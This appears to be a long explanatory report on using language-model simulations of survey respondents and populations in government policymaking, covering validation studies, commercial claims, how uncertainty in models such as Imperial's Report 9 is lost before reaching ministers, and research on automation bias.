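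Richer information about each person should help, and the best-known evidence that it does comes from Park and colleagues' *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans, used GPT-4o to build an agent from each interview, and gave both the people and the agents questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked them again two weeks later and divided the agents' accuracy by the people's consistency. The result was 85%. If people repeated 80% of their answers and the agents matched 68%, for example, the agents would score 85%. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* reports that the agents matched their human counterparts' answers with 85% accuracy, which makes the figure sound like the share of answers that matched.

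Digital twins did much worse on a wider range of tasks. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng and colleagues at Columbia University, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the twins with the people in 19 pre-registered experiments, on topics including news, luxury goods and the labour market. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with the people's answers, and were only slightly better than those the language model gave without any personal information. Park's result may have been better partly because an interview about someone's life and politics helps a model predict their answers to a social survey more than their responses in an unfamiliar experiment. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) has since repeated the 19 experiments on a platform that other researchers can use.

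Buyers should also ask how synthetic respondents compare with older statistical methods, such as partial pooling. If a survey reached only 20 women in their sixties, partial pooling would combine their answers with the pattern in the rest of the sample, giving the women's own answers more weight if the survey had reached more of them. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) compared the two approaches on a Korean survey of media use, with synthetic answers from Google's Gemini and a Korean model, EXAONE. Partial pooling gave better estimates than the synthetic answers did by themselves. That advantage did not extend to using synthetic answers as an extra input to a statistical model, which may be a better use for them.

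Most of these participants were American, and most of the questions had little to do with public policy. *Beyond WEIRD* makes the same criticism of the field as a whole. In *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to those officials face. They simulated how people in Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China would feel about pointless paperwork and delay, using 200 agents for each place, and compared the agents with 120 to 150 real participants in each. They tested GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

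In Germany, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both identified the participants' three strongest emotions, which were anger, frustration and confusion. Participants in mainland China mainly showed fear, surprise and anger, but no model put fear in its top three. GPT-5 agents given a cultural background and personal details scored 0.2 for China on a scale from 0 to 1, the score for naming one of the three emotions. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.42 to 0.10 with the same information.

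The pilot tested a single scenario, set in a university. The researchers treated the human results as the truth, but software had inferred those emotions from the participants' faces, while the agents reported theirs as numbers. That difference may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a ministry in Beijing that relied on these agents would probably not learn that its forms frighten people.

### Predicting who gains and who loses

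A minister usually wants to know more than what people would say in a survey. GPS-Bench tests whether language models can predict what happens to policies, mostly ones on AI governance, and whom they affect. The model receives public records from before each decision and predicts whether the measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose. GPS-Bench scores these predictions mainly against 679 cases that people coded from official records and other evidence.

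A rule that used only the jurisdiction considering a measure to predict whether it would pass scored 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model scored 0.80 when given the measure's text, and 0.89 when also given information about the events that led up to it. The score of 0.80 would have seemed like a good result without the simple rule for comparison.

The test also compared one prompt about all the stakeholders with a separate agent for each. The single prompt scored 0.77 on predicting who gains and who loses, while the separate agents scored 0.65. Letting the agents exchange messages for three rounds raised their score to 0.70. As in Prolific's test, the more elaborate simulation predicted less accurately than one direct question. Le and colleagues still value the agents because their messages show which actors might form an alliance and why, and an analyst can check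 those proposals against the record.

The study's best results came from training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on past cases. Training raised the model's score for gains and losses from 0.60 to 0.72 on human-coded cases. The study's highest score for gains and losses, 0.85, comes from a different set of cases, and another language model wrote some of the answers used to calculate that score.

Past policies are a flawed test for a recent language model because its training data may include the outcomes it is supposed to predict. For policies from 2024 onwards, the researchers therefore used an old version of GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, as their main model. They also tried DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 only as an upper limit, because its training data could have included the outcomes. This makes the models an official would want to use the hardest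 to test on past policies. As a fairer test, the researchers have stored 68 predictions about pending measures and plan to score them after the US Congress adjourns in January 2027.

Language models also play governments in simulated crises. Le and colleagues point out that studies of such games in 2023 and 2024 examined how the agents behaved, including whether they escalated, but not whether real governments had behaved the same way. Their own 2026 experiment simulated a trade conflict, with 13 actors responding to America's 2022 restrictions on chip exports to China. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which crossed the divide between the US and China. When the researchers told the agents to reach across it, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Officials might conclude that cooperation was hopeless or likely, depending on which set of results they saw. Because a single instruction made this difference,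 anyone who briefs officials on such a game should show them the instructions and the results of changing them.

### What companies claim and what governments use

Ben Warner and Alex Cooper founded Electric Twin, a British company that sells simulated audiences. Warner was Boris Johnson's chief data adviser during the pandemic and set up 10DS, the data science unit in Downing Street. Cooper directed mass testing at the health department. Simon Case, formerly Britain's most senior civil servant, has joined the board. Government Transformation's *Permission to go* repeats the company's claim that its models replicate a population's responses with 96% accuracy, 100,000 times faster than a survey.

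Artificial Societies, a competitor, says Electric Twin reports 95.5% on a measure based on mean absolute error, and 92% on a stricter one. Another competitor, neuroflash, says the 96% is a simplified version of those two figures. If they are right, a buyer should ask how well a simple guess or a basic statistical model would have done on the same questions. Electric Twin's product may be much better than a guess, but a buyer can't tell that from the percentage alone.

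Warner suggests that the energy department could use simulated audiences to explore policies and look for side effects, and that the Treasury could test ideas it cannot discuss openly for fear of moving markets. He recalls working on Johnson's green industrial plan without survey data on many questions, because there was never time to collect any. But these uses are proposals, and the article names no government customer. Warner says Whitehall is hard to sell to because government procurement is difficult to get through. The company's named customers include News UK and the mobile phone operator Lebara. Digiday reports that The Times checked the product against a tenth of its audience data, which it had held back for the test, and got a score of about 92%.

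In July 2026, researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) and New York University published seemingly stronger evidence. They gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in the UK through seven online sampling services and compared their answers with Electric Twin's simulated answers. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that the simulated answers fell within the range of the human samples on most questions.

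That range could be very wide, because the human samples differed by as much as 20 points on voting intention. If one service put a party at 20% and another at 40%, a simulation could pass with any figure in between. Weighting the samples to match the population's age, sex, education and past votes removed more than 80% of the differences between services, which would shrink a 20-point gap to less than 4 points. So the result is impressive if the simulation fell inside the weighted range, but much less so if it fell only inside the unweighted one. The study also compared the simulation with other surveys, not with an independently known outcome such as an election result.

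Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* shows that the study was written by Michael Muthukrishna, a professor at both universities, and Warner himself. Electric Twin paid for it. Lagonsin reports that both men disclosed that they hold shares in the company and have founding or advisory roles there. They registered their plan in advance, and a polling firm, Stack Data Strategy, did the human fieldwork, which limits some kinds of bias. But the study was not an independent evaluation, although Warner said it had "independent oversight". The sceptics have interests too, since Prolific and Verasight both make their money from surveys of real people. An agency considering a purchase would do better to run its own test, using questions whose answers it has collected but not published.

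Gallup, the American polling company, is testing simulated responses with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers who developed the interview-based agents. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) reports that about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Gallup builds agents from these interviews and compares the agents' answers with those of real panel members. It found the early results close enough to continue, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures.

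Gallup's plans are more informative than its results so far. It intends to measure how fast accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, how well the agents reproduce differences between groups, and how quickly they go out of date. Those are the right things to measure for policy work, where questions are new and circumstances change. For now, Gallup says it will not use simulated responses in its published population estimates or present them as human answers. It sees them as a way to test draft questions and find hypotheses before it surveys people.

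### An evacuation plan

The best-documented case of such a simulation changing real plans comes from a university, not a government department. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe working for 16 months with five university staff responsible for emergencies and crisis communication. They write that, to their knowledge, policymakers had not yet made these systems part of their practice.

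The researchers first simulated 100 students spreading misinformation during a lockdown. The staff doubted this was useful because they couldn't check it against a real emergency. The researchers then switched to simulating an evacuation of the graduation ceremony, an annual event that everyone could watch. When the staff saw a version with 500 students, they immediately noticed what was missing, including disabled people, narrow aisles and the volunteers who direct the crowd.

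The researchers then watched the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of the attendees were relatives or friends, and the worst crowding came when students went to look for them. The final version had about 13,000 agents. GPT-4.1 generated each agent's destination and messages, while a conventional program moved the agent through the stadium.

The staff had expected the volunteers' positions to matter, but they made little difference in the simulation. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the simulated time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. The staff changed how they train volunteers, wrote separate procedures for different kinds of emergency, and submitted the exit for a feasibility review.

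Some of these benefits did not depend on accurate predictions. One staff member said that everyone imagines a "blank human" in their usual planning exercises. The flaws in the early versions prompted the staff to mention families and wheelchair users. This supports Epstein's argument for writing a model down.

The 23% figure has weaker support. The staff came to trust the simulation because its calm exit took about 20 minutes, as the real one does. But the researchers had watched the ceremony and added the families before they made this comparison, so the match does not show that the simulation can predict an event they had not observed. A calm exit also doesn't show what people do when they hear about a bomb. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real emergency to compare with the simulation and did not test whether the new plans make anyone safer.

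They nevertheless recommend starting with a routine event that people can check, then extending the trust to events they can't, an approach they call a "trust bootstrap." It is hard to see how else anyone could plan for a rare disaster. But automation bias might begin the same way, with officials relying on a model for one purpose because it did well at another. The university's risk was small because the new exit was subject to a feasibility review. A minister who trusted a simulated response to benefit cuts because a simulated opinion poll had done well might have no such review.

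### Three conditions for using the results

Luo and colleagues at Berkeley, who doubted that better data could fix simulations of marginalised groups, want firm conditions met before any such simulation informs an important decision. They worry about accurate simulations as well as inaccurate ones, because a government could use a good model of how immigrants respond to policy to design better services for them or to find the most effective way to drive them out.

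Their first condition is that officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding. It should not play a significant role unless its developers have checked it against what members of the group say about their own lives, involved them in producing the calibration data, and stated what the model cannot capture. The second is participation, which means that the people a model represents should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes it measures, not merely comment on the results. The last is accountability, which means that a named person answers for each important choice, someone outside the commissioning body validates the simulation, and those affected have a formal way to challenge it.

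The university's simulation would not have met all of these conditions. Staff helped design it, but the students, relatives and disabled guests it represented did not, and its own developers validated it. That seems forgivable for an evacuation plan. The conditions look much more reasonable for a simulation of how disabled people would cope with losing a benefit, because thousands of people could lose their income if the answer is wrong, and they would know things about their lives that no analyst does.

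Even there, Luo and colleagues go too far in requiring that any divergence between a model and a community's reports count as a failure of the model. People can be wrong about themselves. For example, claimants who say they would appeal against a decision may never do so. A divergence is therefore a reason to investigate both the model and the reports.

They also ask developers to publish a report with each simulation and to update it whenever someone uses the simulation for a new problem. The report would state who built the model and whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that validation was sufficient, who should interpret the results, and how earlier uses turned out. It might also slow the process they warn of, in which a provisional result gains authority once it enters the policy record.

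That could easily happen at the university. Its emergency team recorded the changes in an official report in August 2025 and committed to using the simulation again. The team usually bases each year's plan on the previous one, so in a few years a new staff member may inherit a procedure for bomb threats without knowing that the simulation behind it was compared only with a crowd walking calmly to the exits.

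## How uncertainty is lost between the analyst and the minister

A government can lose information about a policy simulation's omissions within a day, because the result usually reaches a minister through a series of documents, each shorter than the last.

Suppose an analyst models an epidemic to estimate how many people will be in hospital at its peak. She runs the model 1,000 times with different plausible inputs, always assuming that people halve their contacts. The middle result is 12,000 patients. In 900 of the runs the peak falls between 6,500 and 22,000, and in 270 it exceeds 15,000, the number of beds. She also tries a version in which people tire of the rules after a month. It gives 25,000 patients but fits the early data less well, so she moves it to an appendix. Neither version can estimate how many nurses will be off sick.

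| Document | The result as it appears there | What the writer has cut |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report (60 pages) | 12,000 patients if contacts halve, with 90% of runs between 6,500 and 22,000; 25,000 in the rejected version; no estimate of staff sickness | Nothing |
| Summary (two pages) | 12,000 patients (6,500 to 22,000) if contacts halve | The rejected version and the question about staff |
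| Minister's briefing (one paragraph) | About 12,000 patients if contacts halve | The range |
| Public statement | 12,000 patients, and 15,000 beds for them | The condition |

Each cut is defensible, since no minister can read 60 pages about every decision she makes in a day. But she now believes that she has 3,000 beds to spare, even though hospitals ran out of beds in more than a quarter of the analyst's runs. She never heard about the version in which they were 10,000 beds short.

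### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first Covid lockdown, a team led by Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce Covid-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. The team adapted an influenza model to simulate individual people in their homes, schools and workplaces. They assumed that each early case would infect 2.4 other people and that about 0.9% of those infected would die.

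Report 9's famous figure of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain depended on the government taking no control measures and people not changing their behaviour on their own. The researchers called this combination unlikely. The figure also excluded any extra deaths from hospitals running out of room. When the researchers varied the assumed reproduction number of 2.4 between 2.0 and 2.6, the total ranged from about 410,000 to 550,000.

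The comparison between policies was more useful to a minister. If the government isolated cases, quarantined their households and kept the over-70s away from other people, deaths in the model fell by about half, to roughly 250,000. Even then, patients at the peak would need about eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. The team concluded that only suppression was viable, meaning measures strict enough to make the epidemic shrink, and that these might have to continue until a vaccine arrived. It did not consider the economic or ethical implications, and it warned that nobody knew how people would respond to such long restrictions.

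Public accounts soon left out most of this. The Independent later described the study as finding that as many as 500,000 people could die if the virus spread unhindered. That is a fair newspaper summary, but it includes only one of the two conditions, and "as many as" presents a central estimate as a maximum, although some of the team's own runs exceeded it.

The evidence that Report 9 drove the lockdown is mixed, although The Independent reported that people widely understand it to have done so. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told MPs that ministers already had an even higher figure, which his department had calculated from infection and death rates in the 1918 flu. The government also announced stringent restrictions on the day Report 9 came out, so its publication can hardly have prompted them. Earlier Imperial work may have prompted them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023)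 heard that on 10 March Ferguson emailed an Imperial paper on the timing of restrictions to a Downing Street adviser because he was extremely keen for the Prime Minister to see and understand it. The adviser, Ben Warner, later co-founded Electric Twin.

The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would do anything to slow the epidemic, and within days nearly everyone had done something. Far fewer people died in the first wave, and some critics have called the projection a failed forecast, but that comparison proves nothing about the model. Because the condition never came true, nobody can confirm the projection either, just as nobody can confirm DWP's first poverty estimate. Nor can the number of lives the lockdown saved be calculated by subtracting the actual deaths from 510,000, since many people would have stayed at home without a lockdown. Later data could test some of the model's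 inputs, such as the share of infected people who died.

### What reached ministers

Ferguson's email bypassed the official route. Modelling results normally went first to SPI-M-O, a committee of modellers from several universities. According to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the committee's secretariat drafted documents summarising the different teams' results, and each team approved them. These documents went to SAGE, the wider scientific advisory group, which agreed a consensus. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the Chief Medical Officer for England, Chris Whitty, then took that consensus to ministers.

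This route could lose the modellers' confidence as well as their doubt. BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry it was clear in February 2020 that the NHS would be overwhelmed. According to Oliver, writing for openDemocracy, the Inquiry's lawyer then asked Medley why the minutes of SAGE's 25 February meeting recorded only a need for some worst-case planning for the NHS. Medley said that the people who wrote the minutes would have to answer that. He also explained that the modellers needed clinicians' help to estimate how badly the NHS would be overrun. The modellers seem to have been sure that the NHS would be overwhelmed but unsure by how much, and the minutes conveyed neither point.

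Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, still judged that the consensus system worked on balance. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, quotes the argument for it made by Jonathan Van-Tam, then Whitty's deputy. He said that a prime minister given a range of opinions would ask which one to listen to, and the country would end up relying on one person's view. Hallett wants future minutes to state how confident the group is, what is uncertain and why. That seems to meet Van-Tam's objection, because a minister would still get one answer and also know how much weight to give it.

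The modellers were poorly placed to notice what had been lost. Vallance and Whitty did not report ministers' discussions back to SAGE, which protected the scientists from political pressure but meant they did not know how ministers had used their work. James Rubin, who co-chaired the behavioural science group, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Ministers, in turn, could be unsure where their advice came from. Michelle O'Neill, then Northern Ireland's deputy First Minister, told the Inquiry that she still did not know whether her advisers had been giving her their own reading of SAGE's information or the views of their counterparts elsewhere in the UK. Hallett found no evidence that politicians in Northern Ireland had asked for the underlying papers.

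Some ministers would have struggled with the papers anyway. Helen MacNamara, then the Deputy Cabinet Secretary, said many of them lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material, and Hallett singles out epidemiological modelling as a clear example. Vallance wrote in his private notes for July 2020 that Boris Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". If infections double every five days, 1,000 become about 7,000 in two weeks, but if they double every three days, they become about 25,000. Giving the Prime Minister the range "three to five days" does not convey the uncertainty if he cannot see how different those outcomes are.

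The Inquiry's best-known number also lost its qualifications. In her statement on publication, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett said "the evidence suggests" that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave, a fall of 48%. She gave no range and did not mention that the evidence was a model. A headline from the barristers' chambers Garden Court North, *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, turned this into 23,000 avoidable deaths.

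GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that the figure came from Ferguson's team and that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. Heneghan is not neutral, since he was one of the scientists Johnson invited to challenge the official advice in 2020. His complaint about the presentation is still fair, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

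### Three explanations

The economist Charles Manski puts much of the blame on the people who produce the numbers. In *The lure of incredible certitude*, he argues that researchers commonly report exact predictions that their data and assumptions cannot support. He calls this practice "incredible certitude", using "incredible" literally, to mean not believable, and examines researchers' incentives for doing it.

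His alternative is to show how the answer depends on what the analyst is willing to assume. Suppose a benefit cut would put 100,000 people in poverty if nobody changed jobs, and the analyst knows only that at most 40,000 of them could find work that lifts them out. The data support any answer from 60,000 to 100,000. If she reports only 80,000, readers cannot tell that she has assumed half of those 40,000 will find such work.

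*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates Manski's list of the forms false certainty takes. They include "dueling certitudes", where people make contradictory predictions from different assumptions; "wishful extrapolation", where they apply a result to new conditions using assumptions that do not hold up; and "media overreach", which is premature or exaggerated reporting. In *Acceptance speech*, Manski (2026) adds that false certainty discourages governments from funding research that would reduce the uncertainty, and from choosing policies that would work tolerably well whichever prediction came true.

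The demand for certainty also comes from decision-makers. Ian Young, who was chief scientific adviser to Northern Ireland's health department, told the Inquiry that decision-makers sometimes looked for certainty in scientific advice. Xu argues in *Uncertainty, ignorance and decision-making* that governments used Covid models partly to justify decisions, because models produce precise numerical answers.

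Manski's account doesn't fit Report 9 very well, though, because the report stated both conditions in its results section, where it gave the figure of 510,000. Most of the uncertainty was lost afterwards. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offers an explanation in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew about the awkward tests and judgement calls behind them. People far from the programme, or committed to a rival technology, also doubted the figures. The most certain people worked with the missiles or managed the programme but had not produced the figures. MacKenzie called their position the "certainty trough" because it appears as a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

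In a government department, the people in the trough would be the policy officials who commission a model and brief ministers on it. They know the modellers are competent, but they have never had to choose between two versions of a model that fit the data about equally well. This is plausible, and it is worrying because these officials write the shorter documents. But MacKenzie was generalising from work on missiles, and the Inquiry did not measure who believed the Covid models most. Vallance's notes portray Johnson as confused about the numbers rather than too sure of them.

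*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) traces part of the problem to the numbers themselves, which can describe either a model or the real world. "In 90% of runs, the peak is between 6,500 and 22,000 patients" is a statement about the model, and the analyst can check it by counting her runs. "There is a 90% chance that the real peak will be between 6,500 and 22,000" is a much stronger claim, true only if her model and inputs resemble the world closely enough, and counting runs cannot establish that. A weather forecaster can check the resemblance by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed, but a modeller in the first weeks of a new disease has to rely on expert judgement about what the model leaves out.

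Putting the range back into the briefing would solve only part of the problem. Report 9's spread of 410,000 to 550,000 deaths reflects uncertainty about how fast the virus would spread if nobody reacted. It doesn't account for how many people would have stayed at home unprompted, which could have changed the total by far more. Thorén and Gerlee argue in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* that models often structure the uncertainties that modellers then have to communicate. A minister who sees only the range may reasonably think it covers everything the scientists are unsure about.

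### Whether showing a range costs trust

Advisers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make them look incompetent. Early studies gave some support to this fear. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes one in which about a third of participants felt that discussing a range made the government seem less competent.

Later and larger experiments are more reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read, in place of the range, that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

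Across the four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the range. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 with the sentence and by only 0.03 with the range. The researchers then tested a range in a live BBC News article, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a survey experiment on Covid statistics with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) similarly found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number, but not in its source.

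Van der Bles and colleagues also found that adding the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as less certain, so an adviser who relies on that word tells the minister almost nothing about the uncertainty. Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Participants noticed the range but largely ignored its width, which is what a minister with 15,000 beds needs to know. The researchers suspect that people had no context for judging whether a range was wide. A briefing could supply that context by reporting that hospitals ran out of beds in 27% of runs.

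Van der Bles and colleagues asked members of the public about facts such as current unemployment, not about the projected effects of a policy, and they measured trust rather than decisions. Their results make fear of losing trust a weak excuse for cutting a range, but it remains unclear how often a minister would decide differently after seeing one.

### When a language model writes the summary

Civil servants can now ask a language model to shorten a report, and some of the same qualifications disappear. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. The study checked for three changes. Suppose a paper reports that attendance rose in 14 schools that served free breakfasts. A summary might refer to schools in general instead of the 14,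 switch to the present tense ("free breakfasts raise attendance"), or add a recommendation that ministers should fund breakfasts. The change of tense would be especially misleading with a policy simulation, because it would turn a statement about the model ("closing schools reduced deaths in the simulation") into one about the world ("closing schools reduces deaths").

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 46 of DeepSeek's contained one. When they asked the models to avoid inaccuracies, those numbers rose to 80 and 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Human experts' summaries of 100 full medical articles did not differ significantly from the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries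 of the same articles than in the experts'.

The study is limited as evidence about government because it covers scientific and medical research, not policy simulations, and did not count how often summaries dropped a numerical range. A broad conclusion can also be true. Companies have released much more capable models since testing ended in March 2025, but these may not overgeneralise less, since the newer models in the study tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones.

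Language models also make it easy to summarise at every stage. An official might use one to shorten the technical report, a private secretary to shorten the official's note, and a press officer to turn the shortened note into a statement. If each summary keeps a given condition four times out of five, and the omissions are independent, the condition survives all three about half the time. Human writers can make the same cuts, but some of them have spoken to the analyst and know which sentence she thinks is most important to keep.

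The same tools could help restore the uncertainty. A minister with the full technical report could ask a chatbot which assumptions the 12,000 depends on, without having to admit to a room of experts that she doesn't know. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this use, and it works only if she suspects that something is missing. A summary can read smoothly even when it leaves out a necessary condition. SPI-M-O's secretariat at least had to get each modelling team's approval for its summaries. When an official pastes the report into a chatbot, the modellers may never see the resulting summary.

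## Why people defer to automated advice

A minister given a number without an explanation can ask how it was produced, and a caseworker can read a claimant's file before accepting an automated flag. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to study why people who can check a computer's advice so often don't. Their volunteers flew simulated aircraft, and many later experiments tested doctors, so the evidence concerns single judgements rather than policy simulations.

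### The cockpit experiments

In one early test, pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help them recognise a real fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

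In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid to find out whether having one made people miss things. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the fullest account of the experiment. Each of 80 students completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map.

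Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
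| 6 events where the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the other two figures from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and all but one student followed at least one. Yet they did better overall, because they gave about 11 more correct responses when the aid was right and about six fewer when it wasn't.

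The aid alone was right on 88 of 100 events, and the students who used it alongside perfectly reliable gauges scored 88.7. They made up for between five and six of its 12 failures, but they also got wrong about five of the 88 events where it was right.

### Doctors with wrong advice

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields. In its pooled results on clinical software, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. At that rate, a doctor who would misjudge 20 of 100 cases on her own would misjudge about 25 if the software gave her wrong advice on all 100. This effect is much smaller than the one Skitka found, and the systems studied predate modern AI.

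*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a newer review, covers 35 experiments published since 2015, with 19,774 participants. Some of the effects are very large. In one experiment, 30 doctors read heart traces that came with an automated diagnosis. Wrong automated diagnoses cut the doctors' accuracy from about 85% to 42% among trainee heart specialists and from 86% to 27% among the others. But a few studies, including some with officials, found no general automation bias and pointed to selective adherence or confirmation bias instead.

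Experience reduces deference to automated advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

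These gaps overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with right advice rather than no advice. If a radiologist would get 60% of cases right unaided and 80% with correct suggestions, the gap includes that 20-point gain.

A cleaner method is to record what people think before they see the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, where the important threshold was 25%. In 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to move their estimate across that threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, so on this question the advice did slightly more harm than good. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. The rate would be higher if it were calculated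 only from cases where the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make the pathologists abandon correct judgements more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### How deference happens

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available, and strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the advice anyway. Suppose a system wrongly advises a caseworker to refuse a claimant an advance. She shows the weak form if she never opens his bank statement, and the strong form if she reads it, sees that it clears him and still refuses. She may also look at the relevant entry without taking it in. Making her open the statement would help only with the weak form.

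The desire to save effort explains many weaker cases of automation bias. In an experiment on electronic prescribing, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked the safety of prescriptions less when software could warn them of problems. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work.

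People may also believe that the machine is better than they are. Students in Skitka's study made more errors of both kinds if they thought the aid made them more accurate. Romeo and Conti describe a money game in which participants relied more on advice labelled as an AI's than on advice labelled as a human expert's, even when the AI's advice contradicted what they could see for themselves. Another study in their review found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, but seldom from one colleague to another. A department that has had good results with a fraud model might therefore trust a simulated population too readily.

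But exaggerated faith in machines can't be the whole explanation. The students in the cockpit experiment overestimated how often the aid's instructions were wrong, guessing about 18% when the true figure was 6%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Radiologists in another experiment rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. People's general opinion of a system seems to be a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice.

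People can stop paying close attention to a system that usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not prevent it.

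This explanation fits less well for a caseworker with one claim on her screen. The prescribing experiment suggests that she may be using little of her attention rather than running out of it. Participants who missed errors because the software gave no warning experienced less mental strain than those who caught them.

People may also feel that responsibility has passed to the machine. They often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. People may also make less effort when working with a computer if they treat it as a member of the group. The students in her study followed more wrong instructions if they agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility", and the correlation (0.66) was the strongest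 she found. They answered that question afterwards, though, so some of them may have been explaining errors they already knew about. Her team also tried adding a second person to the crew, but pairs were no better than individuals at catching what the aid had missed.

The evidence is mixed on whether reminding people of their responsibility makes them check automated advice more thoroughly. Goddard and colleagues list accountability as one factor that reduces automation bias. But in one study of hiring decisions that Romeo and Conti reviewed, stressing responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly people checked the AI's recommendations, while warning them that the AI could make mistakes did.

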